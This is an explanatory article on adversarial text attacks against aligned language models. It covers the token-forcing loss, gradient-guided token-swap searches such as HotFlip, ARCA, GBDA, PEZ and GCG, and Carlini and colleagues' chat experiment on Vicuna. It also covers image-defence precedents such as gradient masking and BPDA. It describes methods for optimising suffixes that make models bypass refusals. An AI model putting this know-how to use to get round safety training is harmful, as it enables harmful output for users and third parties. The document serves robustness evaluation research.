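# Weak text attacks and the apparent robustness of aligned language models

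## Text attacks on aligned models and what a failed attack can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, which they call pretraining, and then train it again to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People who study attacks call the result an aligned model. "Alignment" can have a much broader meaning in AI safety, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) state in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that they use it narrowly, to mean not generating harmful content.

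Researchers test an aligned model's refusals with programs that search for text that makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. When a program finds nothing, as often happens, it may be that no such text exists or that the program searched badly. The reported attack success rate is low in both cases, so readers can't tell from that rate alone which explanation is correct.

### What the attacker controls

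A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, each a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Many open models of 2023 had vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for two newer models. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector of numbers (2,880 in the gpt-oss models), and all later computation runs on those vectors.

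A chatbot also wraps the user's message in a fixed format. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and whether it is the developer's standing instructions, the user's question or one of the model's earlier replies. The user can type anything in their own message but cannot change these tokens. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that this hampers an attacker more than one might expect, because the application always adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The attacker therefore never controls the last tokens before the answer, as some earlier attacks required.

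An adversarial input is designed to make a model do what its training should prevent. People write some by hand, for instance by wrapping a request in a role-play. Optimisers produce others, which usually read as gibberish. The most common optimised input is the adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens added to the end of an ordinary request. The attacker may be the user, or a third party who plants text in a web page or e-mail that the model will process.

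Attacks also differ in the access they need. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input changes some measured quantity fastest. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs. At one level the attacker gets back the model's output probabilities, and at the other only the generated text.

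White-box text attacks are mainly useful for measurement. They can seem pointless for a real attacker, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI concedes for its own open models. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know the model's worst-case behaviour and were mostly not concerned with any particular real adversary, so any valid input that broke the model counted.

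### The token-forcing loss

An optimiser needs a number to minimise. The harmfulness of the answer is hard to use for this, because a harmful request has many possible harmful answers and checking one means generating it token by token. Attackers instead pick a short opening for the reply, typically a phrase of agreement, and measure how unlikely the model is to begin with it. Carlini and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both found that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue on its own.

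Write the prompt as tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the attacker's target text as tokens $t_1,\dots,t_H$. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of the target given the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(t_{1:H}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid x_{1:n},\, t_{1:i-1})$$

Each term assumes that the model has already produced the earlier target tokens, so a single pass through the network yields the whole sum.

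Suppose the target is two tokens, "Sure" and a comma. After the bare request, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02, and it gives the comma 0.5 after "Sure". The whole target then has probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 3.91 + 0.69 = 4.61. Most of the loss comes from the first token, where the reply turns towards compliance or refusal. Now suppose a suffix raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9. Their product is 0.54, and the loss falls to 0.62. At any loss below 0.69, which is −ln 0.5, every target token must be more probable than all the alternatives combined, so a model that always emits its most probable token will begin with the target.

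The attacker then tries to choose the suffix tokens that make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. The difficulty depends almost entirely on the kind of input.

### Gradient descent on an image

Images are the easy case. A pixel is a number, and a number can move a little. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It starts from a set $S$ of allowed images, for example all those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some bound $\varepsilon$, and proceeds as follows:

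1. Start from the original image or from a random point in $S$.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection, written $\Pi_S$.
5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the loss stops falling.

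In one line, for an attacker who wants a chosen output:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\!\left(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(k)})\right)$$

(Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign because they raise the loss on the correct label instead of lowering it on a chosen one.) If a pixel starts at 120, with a bound of 8 and a step of 2, four downward steps bring it to 112. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 112.

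A gradient attack isn't guaranteed to find the strongest perturbation, because the loss surface of a neural network has many local optima. In practice, the optima it found were about equally good. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so a single run did nearly as well as the best of them. They tested only small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and they grant that there could be an isolated point with much higher loss that no gradient method would reach. Still, their results suggest that a failed gradient attack on an image model is some evidence of robustness, provided that the gradients are sound.

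### Why the same step has no meaning for tokens

One can also compute a gradient for text by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. The loss is a smooth function of these entries. But a small step along the gradient might turn the 1 into 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over other tokens, producing a mixture that doesn't correspond to any text.

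The same is true of the embeddings. The valid ones are isolated points in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a small step from one lands in the gap between them. Rounding the result to the nearest valid point usually gives back the original token. A longer step can reach a different token, but the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. The new token is far away, so the loss there may be lower or higher than predicted.

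Most text attacks therefore use discrete search, which swaps whole tokens and measures the loss after each swap. Zou and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then tests them by computing the exact loss.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, follow the gradient for longer by letting each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. After an ordinary gradient step, they project the result back onto the set of valid mixtures and apply a second projection that concentrates the weight on a few tokens. Then they pick the heaviest token at each position and judge the attack only by the loss of that real text. In one run, the mixtures narrowed from about 65,000 candidate tokens per position to about ten. Even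 so, many iterations could pass without producing a better real text, and Geisler and colleagues conclude that working prompts made of real tokens seem much harder to find than working mixtures.

How large is the space of real texts? A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3\times 10^{90}$$

possible values. With the gpt-oss vocabulary the figure is about $10^{106}$. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, remark that 20-token strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe. Geisler and colleagues put the usual cost of a discrete attack at more than 100,000 calls to the model, which is a lot of computing and next to nothing as a share of $10^{90}$.

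An attack's chance of success depends more on how common the working suffixes are, and whether following the loss leads towards them, than on the number of possible suffixes. Suppose that one suffix in $10^{12}$ breaks a given model. There are then about $10^{78}$ working suffixes, but an attacker who tries 100,000 at random has only about a one in ten million chance of finding one. Real attacks do far better than random guessing, but nobody knows in advance how much better.

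### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

A successful attack proves that an input that breaks the model exists, and anyone can run it again, but a failed attack leaves open whether such an input exists. When Carlini and colleagues tested early text attacks on aligned models in 2023, the attacks mostly failed. They listed the two possible explanations, which were that the models were truly robust or that the attacks were too weak to test this.

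The point is older than chatbots. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made it formally for image classifiers, and the argument carries over to text with little change. Let $h_i(s)$ be 1 if suffix $s$ makes the model comply with harmful request $i$, and 0 if it does not. The true vulnerability over $N$ requests is the share for which at least one allowed suffix works:

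$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s}\, h_i(s)$$

An attack $A$ does not compute that maximum. It returns one suffix $s_i^A$ per request, and its attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(s_i^A) \;\le\; V$$

because no single suffix can beat the best one. If an attack breaks 8 requests out of 100, the true figure lies somewhere between 8 and 100. Uesato and colleagues call the corresponding gap in their setting the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

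A classifier's error on a fresh random sample is an unbiased estimate of its general error, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. An attack's success rate, however, underestimates how often the model can be broken, and testing ten thousand more harmful requests would only measure that attack's success rate more precisely. This lower bound rises when someone uses a better attack, or runs several and counts a request as broken if any of them succeeds.

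Attacks can differ widely in success rate on the same model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks for up to ten steps each on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GCG succeeded on 36 per cent of the test requests, and a test using it alone would have made the model look fairly robust. A set of ready-made templates succeeded on 86 per cent, and an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 98 per cent.

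An attack's measured success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability only if the successes counted are genuine. A program or a person has to judge which replies are successes, and a judge that accepts harmless replies can push the measured rate above the true one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG's success rate against Llama 2, an open model from Meta, is 34 per cent when the judge matches keywords, 18 per cent when the judge is another language model, and 4 per cent when it is a classifier trained for the task.

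Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would have found adversarial inputs if the model had any, which is more tractable than asking whether any exist. Answering this question requires knowing how attacks fail.

### Three causes of a weak attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways gradient attacks fail, mainly using images. Apart from bugs, the failures result from poor search, too little compute or the wrong objective. All three also affect text attacks, where poor search is a much worse problem.

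Poor search means that a solution exists and would score well on the loss, but the procedure does not find it. On images, this usually happens because gradients are missing or noisy, or because the attack gets stuck in flat regions. On text, the gradient is unreliable from the outset, so the choice of procedure matters more. Geisler and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also works on mixtures of tokens. Both attacked the same model (Vicuna, an open chatbot) for 60 seconds per prompt and ran at nearly the same speed. The earlier method succeeded on 40 per cent of prompts and the new one on 87 per cent, as scored by a simple pattern-matching judge. Image researchers can at least compare defences using a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack. According to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), language models still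 have no equivalent, so "it resisted the attack" can mean very different things in different publications.

An attack had too little compute if it was making progress but stopped early. Pintor and colleagues cite two image defences whose original tests used only 7 and 10 steps of projected gradient descent. Budgets for text attacks vary enormously. The original GCG recipe, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, takes 500 steps with 512 trial suffixes each, or 256,000 trials in all. The ten-step runs of Ehghaghi and colleagues used 128 trials per step, or 1,280 in all. They report that GCG "never" broke half the requests on Qwen3-4B, but by their own definition this means only that it did not do so within that budget, which is about half a per cent of the original. A reader who sees an infinity sign in a table may well miss this. The distinction between too little compute and poor search is also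 less firm than it looks. Given unlimited compute, plain enumeration finds every 20-token suffix that works, so a search is poor only relative to some budget.

An attack has the wrong objective when it minimises its loss but that loss is a poor measure of whether the attack works. This can easily happen with token-forcing, which trains the attack to elicit a chosen opening. The model might comply readily in its own words while that opening stays improbable, or it might produce the opening and then do nothing harmful. Zou and colleagues warn that an attack that targets only the first token can produce a suffix that makes the model ignore the request entirely. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) treat the model, the loss, the search procedure and the input text as parts that can be swapped one at a time, and they found that changing only the target text could raise success considerably. An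 attack also has the wrong objective when it ignores part of the defence, such as a filter that screens the input before it reaches the model. Researchers call an attack adaptive when its designer knows the defence and targets it.

The loss curve helps distinguish these causes. If the loss was still falling when the run ended, the attack needed more compute. Pintor and colleagues check for this automatically over the last ten steps. If the loss fell very low and the model still did no harm, the objective is suspect. A loss that levels off while still high is ambiguous, because the search may be stuck in a bad region or there may be no successful attack to find. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can remove known faults but cannot show that a program has none.

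Researchers have interpreted failed attacks on aligned models in three broad ways. Carlini and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the attacks were too weak and that better ones would succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea of a "work factor" from classical security, which treats a search as a form of protection if it requires enough effort from the attacker. Others think that some models are becoming more robust, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives this view limited support. Extra compute helped attackers more than defenders on every model in the study, but larger models with adversarial training might reverse that in the long run.

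## The case that early text attacks were too weak

Carlini and colleagues accept that alignment training withstood the text attacks available at the time. When they tried two of the leading ones on the aligned chatbot Vicuna in 2023, the stronger made it produce a chosen toxic phrase in fewer than one test case in ten. But they think these results are weak evidence that Vicuna is robust, because the attacks were too weak to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. They also think developers who rely on such attacks may release models they wrongly believe are safe. They draw a comparison with cryptography, where designing a secure cipher requires knowing how to break ciphers.

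Most of these attacks came out of work on other problems. All of them are limited because a gradient describes the loss only near the current token, and they use different methods to address this.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attacker could find the best single-token swap in a 20-token suffix by trying every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, that takes 640,000 runs of the model for one step of the attack. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every swap from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

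HotFlip takes the slope of the loss at the current token and assumes that it stays the same all the way to the new one. Let $e_{x_i}$ be the embedding of the current token in position $i$ and $e_v$ the embedding of a candidate $v$. The estimated change in the loss is

$$\hat\Delta_i(v) = (e_v - e_{x_i})^\top\, \nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}$$

and the attacker picks the candidate with the most negative value. This is a first-order estimate, because it uses the slope of the loss and ignores the curvature. (Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly swapped single characters, and looked for the largest increase because they wanted to raise the loss on the correct label.)

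Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the estimate to build triggers, short sequences that cause the same error when attached to any input. Their search works like this:

1. Fill the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the", repeated.
2. Attach it to a batch of inputs and compute the average gradient at each trigger position.
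3. Score the whole vocabulary with the formula above and keep the best $k$ candidates for each position, for example 20.
4. Go through the positions from left to right, measure the actual loss with each candidate in place, and carry forward the few best sequences, for example five. This is called beam search.
5. Repeat with the new trigger.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler, related method that changes one position at a time. It shortlists the 10 to 100 tokens with the best estimates, runs the model once for each, and keeps the one that performs best.

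### How the estimate goes wrong

A toy example shows why the shortlist needs checking. Let each embedding have only two coordinates, and let the loss be

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = 4 - 2x + x^2 + y^2$$

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 4 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so the loss falls fastest to the right. There are two candidates.

| Token | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
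| Current | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| B | (1.5, 2) | 1 | 7.25 |

The estimate ranks B first, although switching to B would nearly double the loss and only a switch to A would reduce it. B scores well because it is 2.5 units away. Most of that step goes sideways, but the part that goes to the right is still longer than A's whole step. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the same fault in GCG, which came after the attacks of early 2023. GCG can prefer a token because the step to it is large, even when that step departs from the direction of steepest descent.

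Measuring the true loss corrects the mistake as long as A is on the shortlist. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), which uses the same formula, calls the approximation "imperfect" and checks the 50 best candidates for that reason. But 50 tokens are about 0.16 per cent of a vocabulary of 32,000. If the approximation ranks 50 distant tokens above A, the attack never tries A, and the loss stops falling just as it would against a robust model.

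Restarting the search may not reveal that it missed better triggers. Wallace and colleagues started from several random triggers and reached a similar loss each time, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist. Mądry and colleagues saw the same agreement between restarts on images. On text, this agreement is weaker evidence that the search has found the best triggers, because every restart uses the same faulty ranking and may miss the same tokens.

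### Averaging the estimate

The strongest of these attacks, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), changes the ranking itself. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, observe that first-order estimates get worse with distance. They therefore put several random tokens $v_1,\dots,v_m$ into the position, compute the gradient at each, and rank every candidate by the average:

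$$\tilde{s}_i(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_v^\top\, \nabla_{e_{v_j}}\mathcal{L}$$

Lower scores are better here, but Jones and colleagues maximise an objective, so their signs are reversed. The model can process the random tokens in one batch, which keeps the extra overhead small. ARCA then computes the exact objective for the top candidates, keeps the best and moves to the next position. The method is called coordinate ascent because it changes one token at a time while holding the others fixed.

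Suppose the random draw in the toy example gives the current token, A and B. Their gradients are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 4), which average to about (−0.33, 1.33). A now scores −0.33 and B scores 2.17. A ranks first because the average includes the gradient at B, which reflects how steeply the loss rises in that direction.

Jones and colleagues tested how much this helps by searching for prompts that make GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with no safety training, continue with a specific toxic phrase. For three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded 58 per cent of the time and AutoPrompt 29 per cent. Because the phrase was fixed, the whole difference came from the averaging. Someone with only AutoPrompt would have concluded that half of the phrases ARCA could elicit were impossible, or nearly impossible, to elicit.

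Both figures exclude the phrases that no method elicited in any run. With those included, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Jones and colleagues point out that some phrases may be impossible to elicit with any prompt, so they drop the ones that were never elicited. This probably overstates every method's success rate, since some of the dropped phrases may have had prompts that nobody found. The ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues raised about aligned models was already present in tests of an unaligned model.

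### Searching between the tokens

Two other methods use the gradient in the ordinary way and deal with real tokens afterwards, or alongside. GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced, searches for a probability distribution over texts. It keeps a table with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. At each step it turns every row into a mixture of tokens, as Geisler and colleagues' later method does, but with some random noise added so that one token tends to dominate. With weights $\pi_i$, the model receives the average embedding

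$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\, e_j$$

Every operation is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the table. At the end, the attacker draws real tokens from the distribution and tests them.

The search is weak because it lowers the loss of mixtures of tokens, and a mixture can have a lower loss than any token in it. On the toy loss above, tokens at (1, 2) and (1, −2) each have a loss of 7, but an equal mixture of them is at (1, 0), where the loss is 3. GBDA's noise is meant to reduce this problem by keeping the mixtures close to single tokens, but Guo and colleagues warn that a sampled text may still fail after the search has succeeded. They draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first that works.

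*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents PEZ, a method that keeps rounding from erasing small steps in the search for a prompt. Some earlier methods took a gradient step in embedding space and then rounded to the nearest real token. Suppose that two tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line, the search starts at 0, and each step is 0.2. Rounding returns the search to 0 every time. PEZ keeps an unrounded copy of the prompt. At each step, it rounds this copy to real tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded prompt, and applies the step to the unrounded copy. The unrounded copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the rounded prompt switches to the token at 1.

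This prevents the stalling, but the gradient is still as unreliable as before. Carlini and colleagues did not try PEZ. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of about 0.05 out of 1 for both PEZ and GBDA, and 0.36 for ARCA, in a 2023 competition that included forcing a model to produce planted outputs.

### What the attacks were built for

These methods all worked well on the tasks they were designed for. HotFlip fooled a news classifier on more than 90 per cent of stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only high-confidence errors. With a lower confidence threshold, it needed to change only about 4 per cent of the characters. Wallace and colleagues tested a model on whether one sentence follows from another, and found single words that cut its accuracy from about 90 per cent to below 1 per cent. GBDA cut a news classifier's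 accuracy from 95.1 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

A classifier is an easy target. The news classifiers that HotFlip and GBDA attacked had only four categories, and any wrong one counted as a success. GBDA also began with most of its weight on the original text and often needed to change only a word or two. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, replacing "camel" with "animal" was enough. An attacker who wants a chatbot to say one particular thing has no useful text to start from and has to make that thing more probable than everything else the model might say.

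AutoPrompt and PEZ were designed for purposes other than attacking models. Shin and colleagues built AutoPrompt to find out what language models know. With its prompts, Google's BERT model filled in 43.3 per cent of missing facts correctly, compared with 34.1 per cent for the best earlier prompts. They describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because a model may fail to produce a fact it has stored if the prompt is badly chosen. An attack's success rate is likewise a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because a weak attack can miss prompts that would succeed. Wen and colleagues used PEZ mostly to write prompts for image generators. Its eight-token prompts reproduced target pictures about as well as a specialised tool's prompts of roughly 77 tokens.

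Earlier attacks on text generators also had more freedom than an attack on a chatbot allows. Wallace and colleagues found a six-token trigger after which 63 of 100 samples from GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement, and they accepted any output of that kind. ARCA, by Jones and colleagues, was the closest to what Carlini and colleagues needed, because it could aim at an exact phrase. Across a range of prompt lengths, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time in finding a prompt that GPT-2 completed with a given US senator's name, while AutoPrompt succeeded 58 per cent of the time and GBDA never more than 5 per cent. But ARCA's tests let the attacker write the whole prompt, up to the first word of the answer.

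### The chat experiment

Carlini and colleagues removed that last advantage. Each of their test cases pairs an ordinary conversation with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens that the attacker tries to make the model say. The phrases come from Jones and colleagues, and the conversations come from Open Assistant, a public dataset of exchanges between a person and an assistant. Each conversation is cut off after a random number of rounds. The attacker may add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question, so the fixed marker that opens the model's turn separates the attack from the answer. The attack succeeds if the phrase appears anywhere in the reply. The model always picks its most probable token, which removes chance from the result.

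Carlini and colleagues ran ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. They left out HotFlip and the triggers from Wallace and colleagues, on the grounds that ARCA generalises and outperforms both. GPT-2 had neither chat training nor alignment. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaMA as trained to chat but not explicitly aligned, although the LLaMA that Meta released was a plain pretrained model. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA trained further to behave as an assistant and avoid harmful output.

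| Model | Aligned? | ARCA, before question | GBDA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% ± 4 | 12% ± 3 | 84% ± 3 | 16% ± 3 |
| LLaMA | No | 2% ± 1 | 1% ± 1 | 61% ± 6 | 10% ± 1 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% ± 2 | 0% ± 1 | 8% ± 2 | 1% ± 1 |

The GPT-2 and LLaMA rows make it less clear that alignment is a good defence, although it looks like one on the Vicuna row alone, as Carlini and colleagues say in their introduction. When the attack tokens come before the question, ARCA succeeds on LLaMA 2 per cent of the time, which is no better than its 6 per cent on Vicuna. LLaMA had no alignment training, so something else about it must have defeated the attack, and the experiment doesn't identify what. Perhaps the question that follows the attack tokens influences LLaMA's reply much more than it does GPT-2's, and outweighs the tokens.

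When the tokens come after the question, however, ARCA succeeds on 61 per cent of cases against LLaMA and 8 per cent against Vicuna. This looks like an effect of alignment, or at least of the extra training that turned LLaMA into Vicuna. But that training also taught Vicuna to answer like an assistant, which by itself should make a swear word a less likely reply, so the table can't separate the effect of learning to avoid harm from that of learning to chat. It is also unclear which training Vicuna had, because the table labels it as instruction-tuned, while the paper's appendix links to StableVicuna, a variant whose developers also trained it on human judgements of its answers. And the lower success rate could mean that most of the working inputs disappeared, or that they still exist and ARCA can no longer find them.

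The GBDA results are the strongest evidence in the table that early text attacks were too weak. With the attack tokens placed after the question, GBDA breaks GPT-2 in 16 per cent of cases and ARCA breaks it in 84 per cent. Both attacks had the same 30 tokens to work with, so in at least 68 per cent of cases a successful input existed and GBDA missed it. A researcher who had run only GBDA would have found that GPT-2, which has no safety training, resisted about five attacks in six. The same subtraction gives at least 51 per cent for LLaMA but only 7 per cent for Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues ran no attack stronger than ARCA, so their results do not show how many successful inputs ARCA missed.

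Carlini and colleagues find the low rates unsurprising. They note that ARCA got toxic phrases from GPT-2 less than 40 per cent of the time in Jones and colleagues' tests, where the attacker controlled every token before the answer, and they expect the fixed marker to lower the rate further. This fits the results for Vicuna but not those for GPT-2, where ARCA did far better than 40 per cent despite the marker. This is probably because the attacker had more freedom than in Jones and colleagues' tests, which limited prompts to between two and eight tokens and barred any token of the target phrase.

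The scoring was lenient, and a stricter standard would have made the attacks look even weaker. Carlini and colleagues read some of the outputs and found a handful that the word search had too readily counted as successes, including one in which Vicuna swore and immediately added that it was joking. The test is also narrower than the word "aligned" suggests. It measures whether an attack can make a model use a given obscenity in an innocent conversation, not whether it can get the model to help with a dangerous request, and a model could resist one much better than the other.

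### The conjecture

From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjecture that an improved text attack may be able to make an aligned model produce harmful output. ARCA had already done this to Vicuna in 6 to 8 per cent of cases. In their abstract, Carlini and colleagues make a stronger conjecture, that better text attacks may achieve as much control as their gradient attacks through images, which succeeded every time.

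"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" gives two reasons to think the early text attacks were too weak. First, the image attacks work by feeding the language model vectors that correspond to no text, which shows that inputs that break these models exist, at least among the embeddings. Second, in a separate test on GPT-2, the text attacks ARCA and GBDA missed most of the solutions that a brute-force search had found.

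The missed solutions weaken the inference from failed attacks to robust models, but they are not evidence that Vicuna is fragile, because they come from another model and from harmless target words. The image attacks do suggest fragility, but a harmful vector may have no real text near it, like the mixture in the toy example that scored well although both of its tokens scored badly. Carlini and colleagues call their evidence strong but say they can't prove the conjecture. They also mention that people were already talking ChatGPT into producing harmful content by hand. This gives the conjecture some further support, because it shows that working text existed for some aligned models, whether or not an optimiser could find it.

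A sceptic might object that one good attack would prove the conjecture but no number of failures could refute it, because its defenders can always say that the next attack will be better. Carlini and colleagues partly answer this by asking that any attack first be shown to find solutions known to exist. If an attack did that reliably and still failed against an aligned model, its failure would be some evidence against the conjecture. ARCA and GBDA had not met that condition, so their low success rates against Vicuna could not settle the question.

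## The precedent of image defences that only seemed robust

Image researchers learned to distrust failed attacks years before anyone used an optimiser to attack a chatbot. In the late 2010s they published many defences that withstood the standard gradient attacks. Other researchers then re-tested some of the best defences and broke nearly all of them. The original attacks had usually failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

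### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking when it removes a model's useful gradients without eliminating the adversarial inputs. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find them, and the model looks robust.

Rounding is a simple way to cause it. Suppose that a defence rounds each pixel to one of $k$ evenly spaced brightness levels before passing it to the classifier. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write this step as

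$$T(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}$$

for a pixel $x$ between 0 and 1. With five levels, a pixel of 0.30 becomes 0.25. Say that the attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.1, that the classifier makes a mistake once it receives 0.5 or more, and that the attacker's loss is $1 - T(x)$, which starts at 0.75. A tiny change to the pixel still gives 0.25 after rounding, so the gradient is exactly zero and projected gradient descent never moves. Yet every value from 0.375 to 0.40 rounds to 0.5 and fools the classifier.

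Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get round this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the loss, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function to compute the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which leaves the pixel value unchanged, as if there were no rounding. The slope is then −1, so the attack raises the pixel. Steps of 0.02 take it to 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and then 0.38, which the defence rounds to 0.5, and the attack succeeds.

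The identity works here because rounding changes a pixel only slightly. Chen and colleagues use a closer stand-in, a weighted average of the levels $c_1,\dots,c_k$ in which nearby levels count most:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t} c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, $g$ rises gradually from 0.28 to 0.38 as the pixel value increases from 0.30 to 0.38, while $T$ stays flat and then jumps. A larger $\alpha$ brings $g$ closer to $T$.

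Rounding can also give real protection. If the pixel had started at 0.26, the attacker could have raised it only to 0.36, which still rounds to 0.25, so no successful attack would have existed. Chen and colleagues certified some robustness of this kind on pictures of handwritten digits, whose pixels fall into well-separated dark and light groups. On small colour photographs, where pixel values lie close together, rounding barely helped.

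### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some of these used steps with no gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, which changed the gradient's direction on each run, or used such a long computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against the steps with no gradient, and averaged the gradient over many random draws against the randomised defences. By their own count, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial images, and their claims held up.

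Designers were more careful after that, and by 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen recent defences and broke them all. They say in the abstract that all thirteen had attempted adaptive evaluations, but in the body they report finding no adaptive analysis for three.

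The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack in some of these cases. The rows use different datasets and bounds, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | Designers' attack | Later attack | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans up the image first) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
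| k-Winners-Take-All (with adversarial training) | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The attacks behind these drops were often simple. The designers of the ensemble had run projected gradient descent for only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48 to 26 per cent. With 250 steps it fell to 10 per cent, and repeated runs plus a second type of attack took it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defences, but no single attack would have broken them all, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks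 on Adversarial Defenses*, showed that part of the work can be. Their program searched through combinations of known attacks, losses and stand-ins. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial images than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so these results don't give a failure rate for image defences in general. The last defence in the table kept 37 per cent accuracy, and they doubted that a better attack would take it much lower, partly because the defence was simple.

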